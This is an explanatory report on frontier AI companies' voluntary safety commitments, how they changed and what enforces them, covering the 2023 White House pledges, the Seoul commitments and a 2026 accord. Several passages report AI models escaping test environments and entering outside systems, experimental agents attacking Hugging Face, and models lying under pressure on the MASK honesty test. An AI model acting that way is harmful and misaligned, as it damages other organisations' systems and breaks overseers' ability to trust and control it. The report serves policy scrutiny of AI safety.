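# Frontier AI companies' safety commitments: how they change, how the companies lobby, and what enforces them

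## What the companies promise and what can hold them to it

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Some laws define the group by computing power and revenue. Since July 2023, these companies have promised to test their models for severe risks, such as real help with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack. They have also promised safeguards such as misuse filters, monitoring and protection against theft. Some have said they would hold a model back until its safeguards were ready.

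For most of that time, no statute required any of this. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) makes the usual case for promising early. Companies can try out rules that regulators might later adopt, and staff can see from a written trigger which protections they must finish and by when. People who disagree about how near the danger is can still agree on the trigger. If no model ever reaches it, the company has spent little beyond the cost of testing.

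Anthropic (2026) gave similar reasons looking back on its own policy. It had wanted to put pressure on its own teams, set an example for rivals and gather evidence that might move governments. It says the example worked, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, but that government action on safety stayed slow. A less flattering reason is that a company writing its own promise chooses what goes into it. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”* (2023), a law-firm commentary on the first White House pledges, pointed out that the companies agreed only to what they wanted to. It found nothing in the pledges about training data.

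### Four forms of promise

When a company makes a pledge to a government, it says publicly, usually alongside other companies, that it will do certain things. Seven companies made one at the White House in July 2023 and sixteen made one at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. These pledges tend to be short and general because every signer has to accept them.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Frameworks are far more detailed than pledges. Each company writes, applies and interprets its own framework.

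A contract binds the company to a particular person or body, who can sue if the company breaks it. But contracts can also make it harder to check the company's other promises. Under a non-disparagement clause, a departing employee agrees not to criticise the company, so the public may lose the only witness who knew whether it kept those promises. Anthropic's 2025 framework ruled out using such clauses to stop staff from raising safety concerns.

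A statutory duty applies whether or not the company likes it. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Each developer writes its own safety rules, and the state attaches legal consequences to them.

### The parts of a safety framework

A company might promise that if its model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, it will not release the model until users' attempts to get that help reliably fail. The Carnegie Endowment paper examines a commitment much like this one.

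The "if" is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. Companies word it differently. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology is met if the model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could give.

An evaluation tests whether a model has reached the threshold. Nobody can run the ideal experiment, which would have novices build and release a real weapon, so developers substitute laboratory tasks with a harmless organism or, far more often, questions about biology. A model that does badly on easy questions probably can't coach someone through making a weapon, but a good score is much weaker evidence that it can, because answering questions is easier than making a weapon. Anthropic ran into this problem when its models came to pass most of the quick tests and a longer laboratory trial gave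 ambiguous results. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. One remedy is for the company to leave a buffer and act when a model comes near the threshold, without waiting for proof that the model has crossed it.

The "then" part consists of safeguards, and the example requires two kinds. Refusal training, filters and monitoring stop users from getting the help from the product. Security protects the model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft, because a thief could remove the refusals. In a practice called red-teaming, the company has testers attack the product's defences to see whether they hold.

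At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group then makes a recommendation on whether the safeguards are good enough. The chief executive or their delegate makes the decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. At Microsoft, executive officers make the final decision. A framework can therefore describe a demanding process and still leave the decision to people who want to release the product.

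The last part is the right to amend, which all twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include. Only nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. The frameworks differ on who must approve an amendment. Anthropic's 2025 framework required a board vote, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with a say in choosing directors.

### Routes of enforcement

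The ways to hold companies to their promises appear below roughly in order from weakest to strongest, though a bad news story can hurt a company more than a small fine.

Anyone with a copy of a promise, some evidence of what the company did, and an audience can start by publicising an apparent breach. This can damage the company's reputation and draw the attention of people with more power. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a model without safeguards that its framework required, and Fortune (2026) reported the accusation and OpenAI's denial. But outsiders mostly work from what the company chooses to publish. Even the risk reports that Anthropic introduced in 2026 "still largely rely on self-reporting", according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

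Staff know more, and they can object inside the company, resign, or take what they know to an authority. The company then loses people who are hard to replace and may lose control of the evidence. SB 53 forbids retaliation against covered employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not to journalists. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also narrowed who qualifies for protection.

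Directors and trustees can refuse to approve a policy change, delay a launch or, at the extreme, replace the chief executive. Only they can use those powers, so everyone else has to lobby them or find someone who can check on them. For example, a coalition that includes the Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, asked California's attorney general to examine whether the foundation that oversees OpenAI does so independently and keeps its agreement with the state.

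Investors and customers can take their money elsewhere, and they have the most power over a company when it is raising capital. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* noted that Florida's suit came weeks before OpenAI's planned share listing, though the timing is suggestive at best. Investors and customers also rely on largely the same company reports as other outsiders, so they may punish a scandal without being able to spot a missed evaluation.

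The law on deceptive statements applies to voluntary promises, because a company that breaks one may have misled the people who relied on it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can bring such a case, and state attorneys general have almost the same power. The 2023 law-firm commentary cites the FTC's actions against companies that falsely claimed to follow a voluntary US–EU privacy programme. The agency judges a claim by its "net impression" on a reasonable consumer, which leaves companies less room to protect themselves through clever drafting. The FTC has also warned AI companies that their commitments to customers count "regardless of how or where the commitment was made", as quoted in MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises*.

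The agency now pursues a narrower range of cases, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes it as concentrating on concrete misrepresentations about AI. It could try to disprove a claim like "We test every model before release", but "We take safety seriously" is too vague to disprove.

The states have been bolder. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT, seeking damages and civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). California followed on 16 November (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026). Its case is closer to frontier safety because it concerns a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, by agents running on experimental OpenAI models. The California Attorney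 General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that its testing was secure and monitored, and that it had not followed its own internal policies. Besides money, the state wants court orders that could change how OpenAI runs its tests.

Statutes written for AI should in principle be stronger, since the state need not show that anyone was misled. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such statutes (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). California's law, SB 53, is meant to have companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence for public bodies to check (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, *Trust but Verify*, 2026). Only the attorney general can sue under it, for up to $1 million per violation. The law's first serious test exposed a gap when state officials said that the Hugging Face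 attack did not meet its threshold for reporting an incident (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). The caption of the November complaint cites unfair-competition and nuisance law, both far older than SB 53. State AI laws also face pressure from the federal government. An executive order of 11 December 2025 told the FTC to prepare guidance on how such laws interact with federal deception law (PPC Land, *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law*).

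A regulator with standing powers can see documents without waiting for a scandal or filing a suit. The European Union's AI Office comes closest to this. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give the office their unredacted frameworks and update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue, the maximum fine would be hundreds of millions of dollars or more, far above $1 million.

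### Broken, changed, read narrowly, untestable

People say that a company "broke its promise" when they mean quite different things. The cases in later sections use four labels.

- Broken: the wording in force called for an action, the condition for it arose, and the company did not act.
- Changed: the company openly replaced the wording before acting on the new version.
- Read narrowly: the company relies on an interpretation that leaves out the case at hand, while others read the same words to cover it.
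- Untestable: the wording is so vague that no observation could show a failure.

To show that a company broke a promise, a critic needs the wording of the promise at the time and evidence of what the company did. The evidence is usually harder to get. If a company acts against its promise and later edits the text to allow what it did, it has still broken the earlier version.

Changing a commitment openly is more honest than breaching it, but the public can lose just as much protection. Anthropic is the clearest example. In February 2026 it replaced some firm commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy with public goals that it grades itself on, and it published its reasons. It has since revised the policy again, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, includes a changelog that goes back to 2023. In a forum post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the employee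 who led the February rewrite argued that the company had always kept the right to revise the policy, but accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. GovAI thought it better to admit constraints than to keep commitments that a company will not follow, but worried that rivals would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Disputes over narrow readings of a commitment last the longest, because both sides can quote the same sentence. OpenAI told Fortune that the Midas Project had misread its framework, but also that the framework's wording, which OpenAI itself wrote, was "ambiguous". No judge settles what a purely voluntary promise means, so the company's reading tends to prevail.

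Some promises are too vague to test. The 2023 pledges relied on words such as "developing" and "prioritizing", and several frameworks promise to bring risk to an "acceptable level", a phrase for which METR finds no agreed meaning. Numbers make promises easier to test. xAI's framework, for example, says the company will deploy a model only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry. Outsiders cannot easily check this because the question set is internal, but the promise is specific enough to be broken. A testable promise can still be weak. On a test called MASK, xAI requires only that a model answer dishonestly less than half the time.

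The label affects what the law can do. Under SB 53, a large developer can be sued for breaking its framework. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Vague wording makes a violation harder for the attorney general to prove, so enforcing companies' own commitments may also encourage them to make fewer precise ones.

### Timeline, July 2023 to December 2026

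| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| July 2023 | Seven companies make safety pledges at the White House |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first Responsible Scaling Policy |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign the Seoul commitments |
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53 |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 |
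| December 2025 | President Trump signs an executive order on state AI laws |
| February 2026 | The Midas Project accuses OpenAI of breaching SB 53; Anthropic issues version 3.0 of its policy |
| June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's experimental agents attack Hugging Face |
| November 2026 | California sues OpenAI |

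## Pledges to the White House in 2023 and 2026

On 21 July 2023, seven companies made safety pledges at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more signed that September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple followed in July 2024. These were the first major commitments by the leading AI companies to governments, and the Biden administration had no AI statute to back them. Fortune (2023) reported that some of the pledges called for outside oversight but didn't specify who would audit the companies or hold them to account.

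In its announcement, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks*, the Biden administration called the pledges "only a first step" towards binding obligations. The companies intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The wording doesn't make clear whether a state law such as SB 53 would count. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but the pledges stayed in place.

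### The eight commitments

The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) is the three-page version that the September signers accepted. Some of its eight commitments contain a fairly definite duty, but all of them leave the companies some discretion.

| Commitment | Most definite duty | Where the wording is loose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Red-teaming | Internal and external testing for major public releases, covering weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication and bias | "Significant attention" to each risk, "where relevant" |
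| 2. Information sharing | Set up or join a forum on safety standards | Companies "work toward" sharing |
| 3. Security of model weights | Limit staff access, watch for insider threats, store weights securely | "Appropriately secure" |
| 4. Outside reports of flaws | Offer prizes for reports, or add AI to an existing bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws) | No minimum reward and no time limit for fixing a flaw |
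| 5. Marking AI-made content | Watermark audio and images or attach data on their origin, and offer a tool to detect them | No date for having the system ready |
| 6. Public reporting | Publish a report on each significant new model, with safety evaluations and known limitations | Dangerous capabilities only as far as it is "responsible" to disclose them |
| 7. Research on societal risks | None | Companies "commit generally" to empowering safety teams, protecting children and so on |
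| 8. Society's greatest challenges | Support research on problems such as climate change and cancer | No amount, and no test of what counts as support |

In Commitment 5, companies promised to mark content only from systems they introduced after developing their watermark, so a company still working on its watermark could keep releasing image generators without one.

The change to the scope clause mattered more. In the July version, commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any the industry had released (the text's examples of released models included GPT-4 and Claude 2). A company still catching up with GPT-4 was therefore not committed to testing a new model or reporting on it. The September version compared a new model with the company's own most advanced one, which should have covered many more releases.

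The pledges may also have required little new. According to a law-firm commentary in the National Law Review, industry leaders observed that the seven companies were already doing what they pledged to do.

### Thirty yes-or-no questions

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to establish what all 16 signers had done. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, written as yes-or-no questions using words from the text. A company scored 1 if its own published documents showed that it met the indicator, and 0 otherwise. The researchers excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, and counted only what they had gathered by 31 December 2024. For questions about a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship.

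The researchers began with blog posts, research papers, model cards and company policies, then used Perplexity, an AI search service, to look for anything they had missed. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement arose because the commitments were ambiguous, which also makes it easy for a company to choose a lenient reading.

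Anthropic's score on model weights illustrates the method. Under Commitment 3, companies must keep the weights in an appropriately secure environment, run a programme to detect insider threats, and limit access "to those whose job function requires it". Each of these three requirements can become a question.

Anthropic got the point for a secure environment because the scorers found that it had described two-party controls and other practices aimed specifically at protecting weights. It got a second point because its Responsible Scaling Policy indicated that it had an insider-risk programme. The policy also described tools for managing access, but the scorers found no specific statement that these restricted access to the weights, so Anthropic missed the third point, though it may well have restricted that access all along. Its score was therefore two out of three, or 66.7%.

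### The results

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points, or 83.3%. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 76.7% and Microsoft 73.3%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with four points. The average was 53.3% in the version of the paper that lists every score, but 52% in the abstract that Wang and colleagues published in the conference proceedings.

Companies did best on marking AI-made content, with an average of 92%, and next best on public reporting, with 64%. Red-teaming averaged only 35%, partly because only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they tested for every kind of risk on the list. They were also the only companies with a documented arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government, through signed agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, access to their models.

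The lowest average score was for protecting model weights. It was 17% according to the paper's abstract, with 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero, but 23% according to its score tables, with ten zeros. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which has full marks in the tables but would need a zero to produce the abstract's figures. Weight security ranks last either way, but the exact average is uncertain.

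Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other companies. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because forum membership helped companies earn up to two of the four points for information sharing. Those two points, out of 30 overall, account for less than a quarter of the gap. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 44.6% for those that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the pledges suited the first group's business better.

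### What a zero means

The researchers accept that a score of zero can mean either that a company did nothing or that it did everything required but did not disclose it. Only commitment 6 required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reason to keep its security arrangements private.

They defend the rule partly on the ground that the companies made their promises publicly and advocated transparency. They also think it treats companies more fairly, since each company controls its own score by deciding what to disclose. On weight security, where companies have the strongest reason for secrecy, at least one company met each of the three indicators. The researchers take this as a sign that others could disclose more without making theft easier. That is plausible for a bare statement that an insider-threat programme exists, but less so for any detail that a thief could use.

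Some of the companies that scored zero on weight security hardly develop models, so the scores don't show that 11 companies left their weights unguarded. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that future commitments should be tailored to what each company does. Their own scoring adjusts for these differences inconsistently. It gives full marks for watermarking to companies that make no audio or image models, because they have nothing to watermark, but makes no similar allowance for companies with few weights of their own to protect. Four of Anthropic's 24 points came from the watermarking allowance.

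Public reporting is different because the companies promised to publish. If a company released a significant new model within the scope of the pledge and published no safety evaluation, it did not do what it had promised. Of the 16 companies, only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earned the point for reporting safety evaluations. The other 11 companies' failure to earn it is about the strongest evidence of broken promises in the study. Anyone accusing a particular company of breaking its promise would still have to show that its model was in scope and that the company had no responsible reason to withhold the results.

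The scoring could be generous too. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even when the company was also doing something that worked against the commitment. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although it encrypts its platforms end to end, which prevents anyone from spotting the sexual exploitation of children there. Wording as broad as "protecting children" gave Wang and colleagues little basis for a stricter rule, and they came to doubt whether such broad commitments mean much.

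Eight of the companies had published their own accounts of how they met the pledges, and the researchers disputed parts of them. Meta had counted its public releases of information about its models as information sharing, but the researchers wanted evidence of something beyond public disclosure. Salesforce had cited its bug bounty without specifying that the scheme covered its AI systems. Both disputes are over narrow readings of the pledges, and each company chose the reading that suited it. Anthropic keeps a web page that matches each of its commitments to the steps it has taken. The researchers preferred this practice, though they did not treat the page as proof that those steps were enough.

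A year after the first pledges, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the seven original signers directly what they had done, for an article in MIT Technology Review. All but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, and less on information sharing, reporting of flaws by outsiders and public reporting. Their own findings largely agree with hers, but both relied on what companies chose to disclose, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

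Even a perfect score would not show whether the pledge had changed anything, because a company that was already testing its models in June 2023 earns the same point as one that started because of the White House. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies should report, perhaps six months after making a commitment, what they did about it and whether they would have done it anyway. The 2023 pledges did not require such reports.

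### The Accord of September 2026

The next set of pledges followed several accidents over the summer. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed tests in which models got further than they should have.

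On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term that Trump wants federal agencies to use for AI. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* (2026) reported that others attended the meeting but did not sign. Amazon and Microsoft, both among the first signers of the 2023 pledges, did not sign the accord. Of the six companies that did, only xAI never joined the earlier pledges.

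The document, titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities," is one page long, plus a page of signatures. It sets out four layers of "controls and audits" for companies that train and deploy frontier models. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the wording.

1. The company runs internal controls on what its models can do and on their alignment (whether they behave as intended), during both training and deployment. The controls deal with risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats. They should also ensure that models do not hack into systems "in unintended ways".
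2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board hears from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

This would be a serious arrangement if companies adopted it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that on the day of the signing The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the second and fourth layers, such warnings would go to a team with the authority to have the problem fixed and to directors who do not run the company. Much would depend on how independent those directors were,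 and the Accord does not define "independent."

### "Believe" and "should"

The main weakness is the wording. The signers wrote that "we believe each company should implement" the four layers, and used "will" only to promise to meet regularly on standards and best practices. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Connor Martin argues that government lawyers would strike out "believe" and "should" at once, because nobody could ever prove such a statement false. Martin used to be deputy director of the US government committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, and negotiated binding agreements with companies. By law, such agreements must be effective, verifiable and possible to monitor and enforce.

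A defender could reply that the title contains the word "commitment". By Mascellino's account, the signers also wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but that they were committing to them regardless. Critics can quote this language, but it sets no date by which a company must have hired an auditor or set up a board committee, so a company that has done neither can plausibly say it is working on both. The FTC would have trouble proving that a signer never believed in auditing.

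The Accord has no penalties either, and no one to impose them. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the bodies that would deal with bad uses of the technology. He did not mention the FTC, the agency best placed to act on a broken promise to the public.

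The administration does have a separate voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, under an executive order of 2 June 2026. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, a group of advocates asked the president to publish the framework and objected to a confidential process. At that point outsiders could not read what the government and the companies had agreed to, or check whether anyone was keeping to it.

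Two signers, Amodei and Zuckerberg, called the Accord "a start". The White House adviser David Sacks, however, declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu read as a claim that the job was done. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) argued for self-regulation on behalf of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Londono judged the document "in many ways a positive step" that left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, wanted legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race.

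Pascal's last point is also Martin's main argument. Companies will move staff and computing power from capability to safety only if a safety failure hurts them more than falling behind, and the Accord doesn't change how much either would hurt. Anthropic had an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025, according to a Reuters report on its leaked share prospectus. Losses that large give a company strong reasons to keep selling better models, whatever its chief executive believes about the risks.

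The promise to meet may matter more than it seems. Amodei had asked the government to waive antitrust rules so that the companies could work together on safety. Martin thinks Trump's signature could plausibly signal that federal antitrust officials would not challenge such talks, although the text contains no waiver.

### The two documents compared

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 Accord |
| --- | --- | --- |
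| Signers | Seven companies at first, 16 in the end | Six companies and the president |
| Length | Three pages | One page, plus signatures |
| Main verb | "Commit to" | "Believe each company should" |
| When testing applies | Major public releases | Training and deployment |
| Outside check | Independent experts help with red-teaming | An independent auditor assesses the company's controls |
| Role of the board | None | An independent committee oversees the controls and audits |
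| Publication | A report on each significant new model | None |
| Deadlines and penalties | None | None |

The 2026 design is better in two respects. It covers training, while the 2023 pledge tied red-teaming to public releases and so would not have covered the unreleased models behind the Hugging Face attack. It also calls for an outsider to judge whether a company's whole system of controls works, whereas in 2023 outside experts only had to help look for flaws in a model.

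But the public can check less of the Accord than of the 2023 commitments. In 2023 the companies promised to publish reports, and Wang and colleagues could at least look for them. Under the Accord, the auditors report to the company's own board. The Accord's four layers also don't mention the theft of model weights, the subject on which companies had the least to show in 2024. Anyone who repeated the study on the Accord would probably find more scores of zero, and those scores would be even harder to interpret.

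### Since the signing

By early November, the accounting firm EY had published a guide for directors, *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026), which urges boards to oversee AI more actively. EY stands to gain if boards agree, because the Accord has given auditors something to sell. But if directors come to treat the four layers as normal practice, the Accord could influence companies without help from the government.

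The clearest public moves by a signer have gone beyond the Accord. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He also proposed laws that would require outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training runs. These laws would turn several main elements of the voluntary pledge he had signed two months earlier into legal requirements.

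Other governments have also sought promises. On 9 November six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google or Meta. The signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

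## The Seoul commitments of 2024, xAI and Google

On 21 May 2024, ten months after the first White House pledges, sixteen companies made new promises to the British and South Korean governments at an AI summit in Seoul. Ten of them were North American: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Mistral from France and Zhipu from China.

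### What the companies promised

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as archived by AGORA, lists the eight White House commitments in one long sentence and then goes well beyond them. The White House commitments had no deadlines, but in Seoul each company undertook to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

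Each company's framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, explain how the company chose them, and give examples. It also had to describe the safeguards that would keep the risk below each threshold, and what the company would do if a model reached one. If safeguards could not keep a risk below its threshold, the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

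Suppose a company decides that it would be intolerable for its model to guide a novice through making a nerve agent. If testers keep getting past the model's filters, the company must not release the model. If the model would be dangerous even unreleased, for example because the company can't protect the weights from thieves, the company must stop developing it.

Each company still sets its own risk thresholds and judges whether its models have breached them. It should take input on the thresholds from "trusted actors", including its home government, but only "as appropriate". It may also change its approach if it publishes the change and its reasons. One requirement limits how vague the thresholds can be: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

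The commitments define frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company that trails the leaders can also argue that it has no frontier model and that the commitments don't apply to it.

### Who published a framework

According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), more organisations had joined by 7 February 2025. METR counts four (the coding start-up Magic, the chip maker Nvidia, and the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax), which brings the total to twenty. The table combines METR's December 2025 count with its earlier list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which describes what IBM and Samsung published instead.

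| | First sixteen signers | Later signers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Framework published | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI (only a draft by the deadline) | Magic, Nvidia |
| Something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) | None |
| No framework | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

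Anthropic and OpenAI already had safety policies before the Seoul summit, and Google published its first a few days before it. Several other signers, including Meta and Microsoft, published theirs in the last days before the deadline. METR counted the same twelve frameworks in December 2025 as it had in the spring, so no signer that missed the deadline had published one by then.

It is natural to say that the companies that published nothing broke their promise, because it had a deadline and anyone can check whether a document exists. Samsung or IBM might answer that they had no frontier model. That answer is harder to accept from Mistral, which the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) calls the top European AI company and ranks last on safety.

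To meet the commitment, a framework had to set conditions for stopping both development and deployment. In METR's comparison, only six of the twelve frameworks did so: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Amazon, Naver and xAI covered only deployment, Magic and Nvidia covered only development, and Cohere covered neither. So at the end of 2025, fewer than a third of the twenty signers had included the central Seoul promise in their own policies.

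### The Seoul Tracker

The Midas Project, the watchdog group that later accused OpenAI of breaching its framework, published the Seoul Commitment Tracker when the deadline arrived. It gave each of the first sixteen signers a letter grade for the quality of its written commitments and, where there was evidence, for how well it carried them out. The tracker's maker described it as one opinionated view and asked readers not to take the grades too seriously.

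In a press release of 19 February, the Midas Project (2025) gave its highest grade, a B-, to Anthropic and an F to six companies. It found that ten of the sixteen companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Six of the sixteen had no framework on severe risks, so at least four of the ten had published an incomplete one.

The group mainly criticized the published policies for having vague and incomplete risk thresholds, even at OpenAI and Microsoft. But it credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing the dangers that safety researchers worry about most, such as biological weapons and models that deceive their developers.

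Letter grades combine two judgements that are better kept apart: whether a company published a framework on time, which is a fact, and how good the framework is, which depends on what the grader thinks a good policy contains. But some of the wording was weak by any standard. In its framework, Meta promised to secure its most dangerous models only as far as was "commercially practicable", while the Seoul text has no exception for cost.

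### xAI's limit on lying

xAI (2025) dated its first framework 10 February, the day of the deadline. It was a draft for "future models not currently in development", so it covered neither the models people were using nor the ones xAI was building. The Midas Project also objected that the draft did not explain how xAI would choose and apply safeguards, according to *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*. xAI had promised an updated version within three months, but took more than six.

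xAI (2025) published the fuller policy on 20 August. It included the two numerical limits on deployment mentioned earlier (1 in 20 for restricted biology and chemistry questions, and 50% for dishonesty on MASK), whereas most companies rely on descriptions rather than numbers.

MASK is a set of 1,000 questions that tests whether a model says what it believes when it is under pressure to lie. The tester first puts the model in a situation that rewards a false answer, then asks about the same fact in a neutral setting to find out what the model believes, and compares the two answers. An answer counts as a lie only if the model's belief is consistent and the answer explicitly contradicts it, so mistakes from ignorance or confusion don't count. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model lies, so xAI allowed a model to lie on up to 499 of the 1,000.

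Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a rate of 71.9% for a new coding model. Users may have had the model even earlier, because xAI said in its announcement that it had quietly released the model the week before under the name "sonic".

In the model card, xAI said the results did "not currently pose serious concerns" because the model was for coding by software agents and the company did "not expect it to be widely used as general-purpose assistant". It suggested that its safety training might be partly responsible for the high rate, since the training taught the model to answer every question that didn't show clear intent to do something prohibited. But xAI also acknowledged that people could use the model for general chat, and gave this as its reason for running the same tests as on Grok 4.

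The card doesn't mention the limit. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, Gallagher writes that xAI justified this by saying the limit didn't apply to a coding model. That goes a little further than the card, in which xAI said only that the score wasn't worrying. Gallagher also argues that a coding agent may pose a greater risk of loss of control than a chatbot, because it acts on its own. A model that edits files and runs programs can do damage that a chatbot can't, so a developer has good reason to want truthful reports from it.

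*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* says that the limit makes no exception for what a model can do or what people use it for. The sentence containing the limit has no such exception, but the policy's last section says that, for some types of release, the expected benefits "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". Its example is a model with dangerous hacking skills that xAI releases to trusted parties because it would help defenders more than attackers.

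xAI could have used that clause to defend releasing the coding model, but the card contains no such weighing of benefits against the MASK result. On the published evidence, "broken" fits better than "read narrowly": the policy set a number, the model exceeded it, and xAI released the model anyway.

### Other models and the same limit

Grok 4 Fast is a clearer case because it was a general-purpose model, so the excuse about coding didn't apply. Users could run it with or without a reasoning step before the answer. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), dated 19 September, gives a dishonesty rate of 47% with reasoning and 63% without. xAI noted the difference but again didn't mention the limit.

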